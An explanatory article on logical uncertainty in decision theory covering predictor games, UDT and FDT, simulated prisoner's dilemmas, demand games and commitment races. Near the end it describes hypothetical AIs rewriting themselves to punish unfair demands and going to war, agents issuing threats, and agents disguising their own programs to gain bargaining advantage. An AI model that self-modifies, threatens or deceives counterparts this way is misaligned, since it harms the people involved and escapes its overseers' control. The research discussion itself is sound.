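# Logical uncertainty about other agents: its effect on bargaining power and on which agents one's decision controls

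## What is logical uncertainty, and when can it not be removed?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows, such as a distant digit of pi or the output of a program whose code and input one has. It matters for decision theory and game theory because an agent can be a program, and another agent may be able to read its code and still not know what it will do. Since about 2009, a small group of researchers, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong, has asked whether this uncertainty can decide which of two such agents gets the better deal when they bargain, and whether an agent's choice also settles the choices of other agents that run similar programs.

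One example is Antihydra, a small Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape) with only six internal states and two symbols. In effect, it starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if, at any point, the list so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Suppose someone builds a bargaining agent that runs Antihydra and signs a contract when it halts. The other party can read all of the agent's code and still not know whether it will ever sign.

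Nobody else knows whether Antihydra halts either. The machine was discovered in June 2024, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, and the question was still open in *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026). That paper reports eleven more six-state machines, found with an AI system, that have short exact descriptions and no known answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts below 10^-200,000,000, using a model that treats the odd and even numbers as steps of a random walk. A sensible counterparty would therefore bet heavily, without proof, that the signature never comes.

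### A coin and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose algorithm an observer knows but whose output the observer does not. If the output depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and the observer can resolve it only by looking. But if the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the uncertainty is logical, because the observer could find the answer by reasoning alone, given enough time.

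Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In logic, a true mathematical claim follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The probability axioms require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, then by the same argument they must be certain of its negation. Giving φ the natural probability of about 10% therefore violates the axioms whether φ is true or false.

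This assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Even everyday reasoning from evidence relies on this assumption. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that one cannot work out how probable a hypothesis makes some evidence without knowing what the hypothesis implies. The usual argument that rational beliefs never expose their holder to a sure loss also assumes logical omniscience, since a bookmaker who has computed the digit can always take money from a customer who has not. A decision theory built on such probabilities treats an agent as knowing the output of every program it has read, so the theory fails for agents that must act before they have finished computing.

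### When more thinking does not help

An agent can remove much of its logical uncertainty with effort. The uncertainty is irreducible when the agent cannot remove it before having to act. This can happen because resolving it requires too much computation, because the agents are simulating each other, or because the question is undecidable.

The most obvious reason an agent can't remove logical uncertainty is that the computation would take too long. The googolth digit of pi has a definite value, and there is a known method for finding it, but no one has the time to run it. Whether this kind of uncertainty can be removed depends on the agent and its deadline. A rival with a faster computer or an extra week may be able to compute an answer that a slower agent can only guess.

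If two agents each try to learn the other's move by running the other's program, neither gets an answer, however fast their computers are. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that this creates an infinite loop, because the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes the same endless chain when a device shows both agents a simulation of the game they are about to play. One remedy, studied in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), is for each program to act without simulating with some small probability ε. The chain then ends with certainty, after 1/ε levels on average, or about twenty if ε is 5%. With three players the remedy can fail, because each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of runs can grow without limit when ε is small. The loop does not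 arise in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where only one player can run the other's code, for a fee, and must decide whether the answer is worth it. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that programs can sometimes avoid the loop by proving things about each other instead of running each other.

Undecidability is the strongest obstacle to removing logical uncertainty. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. For some individual programs, a given set of axioms cannot settle the question either. theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a Turing machine with 230 states that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, contains a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent ZFC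 cannot prove its own consistency. Whether Antihydra is also beyond proof or only hard is a matter of speculation.

Undecidability probably matters less in actual bargaining than it seems to, because bargains have deadlines. Once silence at the deadline counts as a refusal, every agent's answer is computable in principle, as Lloyd (2013) notes in *A Turing test for free will*, and the only remaining obstacle to predicting it is the amount of computation required. The agent that waits for Antihydra to halt is unpredictable only if the other party is willing to wait forever. If the offer lapses after a trillion steps, anyone who can run a trillion steps can find out the outcome.

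Two other things look like irreducible uncertainty from outside. An agent may choose to stay ignorant, either by declining a computation that it could do or by acting as if it had not seen the result. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether two parties should bargain as if they knew less than they do. An agent can go back on such a choice. An agent may also randomise on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy plays each move with probability 1/3, and an opponent who reads the code learns only those odds. As with the coin, the missing fact is a physical event that the code does not contain. If the agent instead takes its "random" moves from a formula and a starting number that are both written in its code, the opponent's uncertainty is logical, and it lasts only while running the formula takes more computation than the opponent can do.

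### Why no program can predict every other program

The diagonal argument, a short proof, shows that some failures of prediction are not caused by lack of skill. Suppose there is a perfect predictor P. Given the source code of any program x that outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and any input y, P halts and correctly reports what x outputs on y.

1. Write a new program K. On receiving some source code x, K runs P to find out what x outputs when its input is x itself, and then K outputs the opposite.
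2. K always halts, because P does and flipping the answer takes one more step.
3. K's own source code is a piece of text like any other, so give it to K as input. K now runs P on the question "what does K output on K?"
4. If P answers "cooperate", K defects. If P answers "defect", K cooperates. P is wrong in both cases, so it was not a perfect predictor.

*Physical unknowables* uses the same construction to prove that no halting test exists. The contrary program enters an endless loop whenever the supposed test reports that it will stop.

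Lloyd extends the argument to programs with a time limit T, which depends on the length of a program's code and input. A program that has not answered by then counts as answering "no". If a general predictor always finished within T, a contrary program built from it could also finish within T, which would lead to the same contradiction. A general method for predicting such programs must therefore sometimes take longer than the programs take to decide.

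K defeats P only because K can run P. A different predictor with somewhat more time can run K to the end. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him, since a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n^2. She can seal her prediction in an envelope for Bob to open after he has acted, but he must not learn it sooner, because an agent that hears a forecast about itself can try to falsify it. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) analyses that case.

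The argument shows that two agents with conflicting interests cannot both predict each other perfectly, but it does not rule out one predicting the other. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each foresee the other's move, each would pick the winning reply and both would win, which is impossible under the rules. At least one of them must remain uncertain, but the proof does not establish which.

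### Odds on mathematical claims

An agent that cannot compute an answer can still assign it a probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. Levine proposes using one when an agent faces an unfamiliar program and has no proof yet of what the program will do. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a logical inductor as a market. On day n each sentence φ has a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, and a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. This condition is a weaker version of the old rule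 against sure losses, and a reasoner with finite computing power can satisfy it. The same researchers proved that a computable algorithm does.

Every price converges over time. The limiting prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, and a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Prices can also become accurate before the theorem prover finds a proof. If a fast procedure generates an endless series of provable claims, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is. The price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" tends to 10%, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits. For a series of programs that never halt, the price of the nth program halting within any given computable time limit approaches 0, even where no proof of non-halting exists.

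The contrary program from the diagonal argument has a counterpart here in a series of programs, one for each day, each of which cooperates exactly when the market prices its cooperation below 50%. Any confident forecast would make the program do the opposite, and the price converges to 50%. In the limit, the inductor avoids confident errors, but it still cannot determine in advance whether each program will cooperate.

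These guarantees concern the long run, but a bargain may happen only once. The criterion rules out only unlimited profit, so a logical inductor may set absurd prices on each of its first million days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, and that the algorithm wastes resources and does not choose which questions to think about. They also leave open whether it handles counterpossibilities well (questions about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true). The theory does not guarantee that an agent with an hour to decide how to deal with one unfamiliar program will assign good probabilities.

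### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

An agent needs more than probabilities to decide what to do when the other party is predicting it. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She has already left, and the agent may take either the opaque box or both boxes.

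An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether it is full or empty, so a CDT agent takes both.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, judged by conditional probability. If the agent takes one box, the probability that it gets the million is 99%, so its expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both, that probability is 1% and it also gets a sure $1,000, so its expected payoff is only $11,000, and EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

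Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore takes one box. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not come from anyone computing the agent's decision. In their example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the simple form of EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while an FDT agent smokes.

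Updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that looks best from the agent's beliefs before any observation, and then follows it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. Judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking one box is worth far more, so UDT takes one box. A card game from Demski and Garrabrant illustrates the difference between choosing a policy and choosing each action separately. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. When she has a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high and costs her $1, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses only 25 cents, so UDT keeps the low card hidden.

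Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she pays for the choice she foresees, whatever reasoning leads to it, and that any agent is free to make that choice. The dispute continues. Agents with limited computing power face a further problem, which Wei Dai acknowledged when he first set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent has to judge how its output relates to the outputs of other programs, but it is not logically omniscient. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that makes these judgements and left how it works as an open problem.

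### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents must each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. Here, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In each pair of payoffs, the row player's comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

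An agent gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does, but both agents get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Against an exact copy of itself, a CDT agent compares its two moves while holding the copy's move fixed, so it defects and gets 1. An EDT, FDT or UDT agent that knows it faces a copy compares only the two outcomes where both make the same move, so it cooperates and gets 2. If the other program is only similar, or if the agent has read its code but failed to compute its output, the payoffs don't determine which comparison is right.

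## What happens to the link between two agents when one computes the other's move?

When two agents run similar programs, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. In a 2009 LessWrong exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai described a case in which this evidence disappears because one agent can compute too much.

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn. A slow agent moves, then a fast agent sees the move and replies. Both follow something like timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, but their programs are not identical, so each expects the other to make the same move without being sure of it. Dai gave no figures. Suppose that the fast agent starts with these probabilities:

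| | Slow agent cooperates | Slow agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Fast agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the fast agent cooperates, the probability that the slow agent does too is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If the fast agent defects, the probability that the slow agent cooperates is 0.1, so defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Given these beliefs, the fast agent should cooperate, and so should the slow agent if it has the same beliefs.

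Now suppose the fast agent runs the slow agent's program to the end. The slow agent's move is then certain whatever the fast agent does next, so defecting is better by 1, whichever move that is. Dai's explanation was that "no uncertainty implies no correlation".

The slow agent cannot run the fast agent's program, but it knows that the fast agent can simulate it, will then regard the two moves as unrelated, and will defect whatever the simulation shows. The slow agent therefore does best by defecting too, and each gets a payoff of 1.

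Dai's principle is correct as a statement about probabilities. With the figures in the table, the correlation coefficient between the two moves is 0.8 before the simulation. Afterward, the slow agent's move is a constant for the fast agent, and nothing correlates with a constant. Similarly, someone who already knows the sum on Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators learns nothing about one display by reading the other. Yet the moves in Dai's case still match, as a bystander who never ran either program would have been right to expect.

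### How the move gets back into UDT's calculation

UDT seems like it should avoid this problem, because a UDT agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before any observation. Seeing the slow agent cooperate does not change those beliefs, and Dai accepted that the correlation remains after the observation.

The link may disappear when one agent computes the other's move. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has a list of programs whose behaviour it cares about, and here one of them would be the whole game, including both players. When the agent receives an input, such as "the other player cooperated", it considers each output Y it could give. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution over the ways those programs might run if the agent gave Y. The agent then picks the Y with the highest expected utility, without ever explicitly updating on the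 input.

But the subroutine has to predict how the slow agent's program will run, and the most accurate way to do that is to run it. The distribution then contains the same move by the slow agent for every Y. The agent disregarded this move when it observed it, but the subroutine has now derived the move mathematically, and UDT as Dai first wrote it has no rule for disregarding mathematical results. Dai saw that the agent might do better with a less accurate subroutine, but his theory optimises only the output and takes the subroutine as given. He left the case as an unsolved problem.

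It is also unclear what the subroutine should report. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks how other algorithms would be affected if a deterministic algorithm gave an output it does not actually give, and finds no satisfactory way to answer. The fast agent needs this kind of answer. It knows that the slow agent cooperates, and must determine whether the slow agent would still have cooperated with a program that defects.

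Comparing the fast agent's possible policies shows where the loss comes from. There are four, because the fast agent has two possible replies to each of the slow agent's two moves. Suppose the slow agent can foresee the policy and picks its best move against it.

| Fast agent's policy | Slow agent's best move | Slow agent gets | Fast agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 3 | 0 |
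| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Match the slow agent's move | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 3 | 0 |

The fast agent's best policy is to match the slow agent's move. It can simulate the slow agent, know its move for certain, and still get 2 by matching. Knowing the move does harm only if the fast agent then picks whichever reply has the higher payoff, and the slow agent foresees that it will. The payoffs in the table depend on the slow agent being able to foresee the fast agent's policy. If it cannot tell a matching agent from one that always defects, it has less reason to cooperate.

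### Does the fast agent have to simulate?

In the first of two replies to Dai, Nesov pointed out that the slow agent's move may depend on the fast agent's move. The fast agent would then find only a rule giving the slow agent's move as a function of the fast agent's, rather than a plain answer such as "cooperate". Dai answered that the fast agent can keep simulating until the slow agent runs out of computing time and has to output something.

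Dai is right that a program with a deadline must produce a definite move. The two agents also can't get stuck simulating each other, because the slow agent lacks the computing resources to simulate the fast one. But the final move contains less information than the program that produced it. Suppose the slow agent's program cooperates only if it can establish that the fast agent will cooperate too. The fast agent would learn only the move from running this program, but reading it could reveal the dependence that makes cooperation worthwhile.

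A commenter on *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma* makes a similar point with a player who can ask a reliable oracle one question. Asking what the opponent will do is useless, because defecting is the best reply to either answer. The player does better to ask whether the opponent will make the same move, because if the answer is yes, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

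Nesov also replied that exact simulation is crude, since an agent can often prove general statements about how a program behaves without running it. He asked why the fast agent would choose a method that leads to mutual defection. Dai replied that in his formulation the agent has no choice, because it does not control the subroutine that decides whether to simulate. He added that exact simulation is sometimes clearly right, as in rock-paper-scissors. Banning simulation would therefore be a poor fix. The agent needs a way to decide when to simulate, which UDT as Dai had stated it did not provide.

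### The agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010, on a private mailing list about decision theory, Gary Drescher distilled these dilemmas into a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". He credited Dai and others with discussing prisoner's dilemmas that had the same difficulty earlier. Vladimir Slepnev later published the problem on LessWrong with Drescher's permission.

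The boxes and the sums of money are the same as before, but the predictor is now too weak to simulate the agent. It knows only that the agent follows UDT and roughly how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The agent takes both boxes in either case.
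3. The predictor cannot follow the agent's computation in detail, but steps 1 and 2 are short, and it can follow those. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
4. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have treated the prediction as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000. The prediction depends on what kind of agent is choosing, but the agent that simulates the predictor misses this dependence because it already treats the prediction as a known fact when it compares its options. Some readers objected that the story contradicts itself, because step 2 treats the prediction as fixed while the predictor responds to the agent's choice in step 3. But step 2 describes only the agent's calculation, so it is consistent with the dependence in step 3.

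In Slepnev's formal model, the agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the version that goes badly for the agent, it searches very long proofs from the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, so it can trace the predictor's whole computation. The predictor searches only short proofs, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that the agent's axioms are sound. This lets it prove that the agent will take both boxes.

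If the two sides exchange axioms and search lengths, the agent has less computing power but gets $1,000,000, a thousand times what it gets with more. It can no longer trace the predictor, but it can prove that the predictor will discover whatever the agent does. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and finds none for $1,001,000.

One objection to the model is that in the bad version the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so an agent that cannot trust the predictor's reasoning may be right to take both boxes. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* raises a broader doubt about whether the problem is fair. In the original Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can follow only sufficiently simple algorithms, so two agents that both take one box might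 receive different amounts.

One possible answer is to use a long series of such problems, in which the predictor is a logical inductor that has seen all the earlier rounds. It would learn whether this agent takes one box, however the agent's program works. This works for a series but helps less with a single meeting between strangers. The problem may well be unfair in that case, but the agent would still lose $999,000.

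### Deciding before the answer arrives

The fast agent could remedy both cases by settling its policy before it learns the other side's move. Nesov proposed a version of this in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box only if it succeeds. The agent first spends M steps, a short search, trying to prove that the predictor will fill the box, and takes both boxes if it finds a proof. But a predictor with sound axioms fills the box only for an agent that takes one box, so an agent that also reasons soundly cannot find such a proof within M steps. The rule keeps the agent ignorant of the prediction for a while, during which it may still prove that the box will be full if it takes one box, and act on that.

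Dai objected that if the predictor fills the box, a proof of this must exist, since the agent can write out the predictor's computation. Nesov answered that the agent would decide long before it reached a proof of that length. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose moves it should avoid predicting, and Nesov conceded that he did not have a complete decision procedure. Nesov also left open the problem of proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor expects it to.

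Abram Demski gives a more general recipe in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent has a logical inductor and can consult its day-n prices when it acts. It chooses its policy using the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), and the policy determines how to use the later prices. The prices on day f(n) do not yet settle what the predictor will do, so the agent can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. If f(n) is early enough, even a weak predictor can repeat the calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result. The agent therefore does best by predictably taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box with probability slightly above 95% and both boxes the rest of the time.

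Demski calls this a "dirty trick" because it works only if f is chosen well, and the theory does not specify which f to choose. One of his examples is f(n) = log n. With natural logarithms, an agent that could consult the prices of day one million would choose its policy around day 14, when the prices may still be absurd. If the agent waits longer, it may already have computed a fact it needed to avoid learning. Martín Soto replied that no general rule can solve this, because an agent would already have to know which facts to avoid learning.

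Demski suggests that in the prisoner's dilemma, such agents might each come to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than their estimate that the other will, a rule close to the matching policy. Two agents following this rule would push each other's estimates up towards full cooperation. The rule is not quite stable, because an agent whose opponent follows it gains by cooperating a little less often than it prescribes.

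### When is it good to be unpredictable?

In Dai's dilemma, both agents would have done better if the fast one had been unable to compute the slow one's move. The LessWrong post *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (swordsintoploughshares, 2018) argues that logical uncertainty about what an agent will do is often good for that agent. The post defines an agent as autonomous with respect to another if the other cannot predict it. Two humans are autonomous with respect to each other, two trivial programs are not, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor can predict the agent but not vice versa.

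Most of the argument concerns what an agent knows about itself. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is already certain it will take the $5. It may then accept the claim "if I take the $10, I get nothing", since in logic a false assumption implies anything. It therefore takes the $5, which confirms its original belief. An agent that does not know its choice in advance avoids this trap. One proposed safeguard forbids the agent from making any choice it is nearly certain it will make, which solves this problem but creates others. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, doubted that self-knowledge is harmful in itself and asked why an agent could not ignore the useless information. The author calls the whole argument "mere intuition".

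The claim about other agents needs separate support, and rock-paper-scissors provides some. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an agent that randomises unpredictably averages 0, while an agent whose opponent can compute its moves loses 1 every round. The opponent gains exactly what the agent loses, so each wants to predict the other and avoid being predicted.

Unpredictability can also benefit both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives an example in which one player could simulate the other to learn their password and steal their money. The other player expects this and refuses to collaborate, so both would be better off if simulation were impractical. A predictor has a further advantage if it can choose what to tell an agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that several different forecasts may each come true if the agent hears it, so the predictor can steer the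 agent by choosing which one to share.

Newcomb's problem is a clear counterexample to any general rule that agents do better by being unpredictable. Taking one box is worth an expected $990,000 against the 99% accurate predictor. If the predictor could do no better than a coin toss, the agent's best option would be to take both boxes, for an expected $501,000, so being predictable is worth $489,000 to the agent.

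Nesov argues that removing all predictability in the prisoner's dilemma would hurt both players. To cooperate, they need to know that if one cooperates, the other will too. They can know this even if neither can prove beforehand that the other will cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, even this conditional knowledge would be dangerous, because an opponent who knew how an agent's move depended on the opponent's own move could exploit that dependence.

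In some games, simulation can create a link between agents that had none. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, neither player can tell whether it is in the real game or inside one of the simulations that the players watch. If it is in a simulation, its choice can affect what the other agent does in the real game. This gives an agent a reason to cooperate even if it cares only about the real world and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent's uncertainty about which copy of the game it is in supports cooperation, and a faster computer would not remove that uncertainty.

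## Can an agent gain in bargaining by being unpredictable or by refusing to predict?

In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, the fast agent's extra computing power hurts both agents, but in a bargain it may hurt only the agent that has it. Vladimir Slepnev described a game that shows how, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the game as an argument against one version of UDT. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount it wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing.

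A human plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that such agents are very good predictors. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a demand of 9 and write 1, since any higher number would leave the agent with nothing. So the human writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

Two equally strong predictors would presumably settle on 5 each, so the agent gets 4 units less because its opponent is a weaker predictor. In the 2009 exchanges, Wei Dai had already asked Yudkowsky why timeless decision theory leads to such "stupid winners". Yudkowsky was not convinced that it does. His theory rests on the intuition that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent.

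The human wins by not predicting the agent, and would do worse by being unpredictable. Suppose the human tosses a coin to choose between 9 and 5, and the agent has to answer without seeing the coin. If the agent writes 5, it gets 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average, while writing 1 gets it only 1. It therefore writes 5, and the human also averages 2.5. The agent will write 1 only if it is more than 80% sure that the human's number is 9. The human therefore needs the agent to predict the 9 correctly, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who wants to be hard to predict.

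The human wrote 9 because they believed the agent would treat any demand as fixed and make the best reply. If the agent were known to refuse such demands, the same reasoning would have led the human to write a lower number. It is therefore wrong to object that the story simply assumes the human is a rock with a 9 painted on it, against which no agent could do better than 1.

### Moving logically first

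Game theorists usually solve a game with several moves by working backwards from the last move. Dai realised that this fails for agents that predict each other, because the order in time no longer shows who is responding to whom. He suggested ordering the moves by which agent can simulate the other. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, B moves logically first. B can treat A's choice as depending on B's, while A has to take B's choice as given.

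Yudkowsky thought moving logically second was always a disadvantage. His example was Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both die if neither swerves. A driver who always responds to the other's choice will swerve for anyone who throws their steering wheel out of the window. Yudkowsky asked for counterexamples and got several. In war, it is better to know the enemy's plan than to have the enemy know yours. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Unlike a demand of 9, the first move in these cases gives the other side information it can use against the first mover.

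Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent put second by its computing power could choose to use less of it. He added that an agent that regrets having more power or knowledge must be using it badly, since it could always act as it would have without it. Dai objected that similar opponents might also choose to compute less, and that an opponent that cannot simulate the agent may not believe it has done so. An agent that lacks the power, and whose opponent knows this, has neither problem. Yudkowsky replied that the contest is over whose choice depends on the other's, and that running out of computing power first does not win it. Timeless decision theory needs very little computation in simple games, and an agent too weak for even that cannot use the theory.

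Since both players want to move logically first, Yudkowsky expected that neither would manage it. He thought they might randomise instead, as players do when they move at the same time, but he had not worked this out. He also argued that an agent does not have to respond to everything it foresees, so it can respond to offers it wants to encourage and ignore threats.

### The card marked "defect"

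Dai's strongest example was a small tournament with three programs. Two run timeless decision theory, and a contestant supplies the third, which the other two read. A random pair then plays one prisoner's dilemma, and neither player knows which opponent it has. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

If the contestant submits a CDT program, that program will defect. Each timeless program has an even chance of facing its twin or the defector, so cooperating is worth 2.5 on average. Defecting gets it only 1, because its twin would defect too. The timeless programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A timeless program in its place would have got 5.

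Yudkowsky compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard marked "D" for "defect". A card that nobody wrote goes logically first, but only because it cannot adapt to anything, and its occasional wins do not make it more rational than its opponents. Someone wrote the contestant's card, however, and chose "D" because they expected the timeless programs to cooperate with it. That choice therefore depends on the programs' choices, and Yudkowsky doubted that it can count as moving first. He conceded that his theory had no complete account of logical order.

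*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* applies the same idea to the demand game. LDT (logical decision theory) is the family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. The post assumes that an LDT agent gives in to a natural rock marked 9 but refuses a player who has decided to imitate such a rock, or who has built a robot that always demands 9. It then argues that no agent does best in every version of this game, whatever theory it follows.

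1. Suppose X always writes 1 against the rock. When X plays against a copy of itself, it averages at most 5, because the two are in the same position. The rock would get 9 against X, so the rock does better in that game.
2. Suppose X sometimes writes more than 1 against the rock. It then gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than 1. A second rock, marked 1, would always get 1 against the first, so it does better than X.

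Commenters objected that the first case is unfair because the payoff depends on how a player arrived at its 9, not only on the 9. The author replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem. The argument shows that no agent can be ideal against all opponents, but it gives no reason to prefer being a rock, since two rocks marked 9 get nothing when they play each other.

The imitator's success depends on whether the opponent can tell it from the kind of agent it imitates. In 2009, Dai suggested that an agent might rewrite itself to be indistinguishable from one that had always used CDT. The reply was that an opponent can still infer that such an agent was probably made that way to gain an advantage. The more agents try this, the less believable each one is, which limits how many can gain by moving first.

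### When many agents commit

Suppose a large population of agents meets in random pairs to play the demand game. A fraction p of them are committers, who try to move first by writing 9 without reading the other player. The rest are responders, who read the other player and make the best reply. Two responders split the 10 units equally.

If a fraction p of agents commit, a committer gets 9 when it meets a responder and nothing when it meets another committer, so it averages 9(1 − p). A responder gets 1 when it meets a committer and 5 when it meets another responder, so it averages p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. The averages are equal when p is 0.8. Committing has the higher average when fewer than 80% of agents commit, so more agents will take it up, while responding has the higher average when more than 80% commit. At 80%, every agent averages 1.8, compared with 5 if nobody committed, and both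 players get nothing in 64% of meetings because both are committers.

Smaller demands do less damage. If committers demand d, with d between 5 and 10, the two types do equally well when the fraction of committers is (d − 5)/5.

| Committers demand | Fraction who commit | Average payoff | Meetings that end with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 4% |
| 7 | 40% | 4.2 | 16% |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 36% |
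| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 64% |

The first agent to commit gains 4 units. Once the population has settled, committers do no better than responders, and both do much worse than when everyone responded.

### Commitment races

A commitment helps an agent only if the other side can still respond to it, so each side has a reason to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. They would do better as a group if they learned about each other before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, while it still knows little. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can end up with incompatible commitments that harm both, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken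 throw out their steering wheels.

This can happen even if neither side wants more than it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each rewrite themselves to punish unfair demands, then go to war when they meet years later because they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

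Both rules give each player 5 units in the plain demand game. But suppose Alice has no use for more than 5 units, while Bob can use all 10. The Nash solution still gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 3⅓ and Bob 6⅔, which is two thirds of the most each can use. If Alice has committed to the first rule and Bob to the second, she demands 5 and he demands 6⅔, which is more than the 10 units available, so both get nothing.

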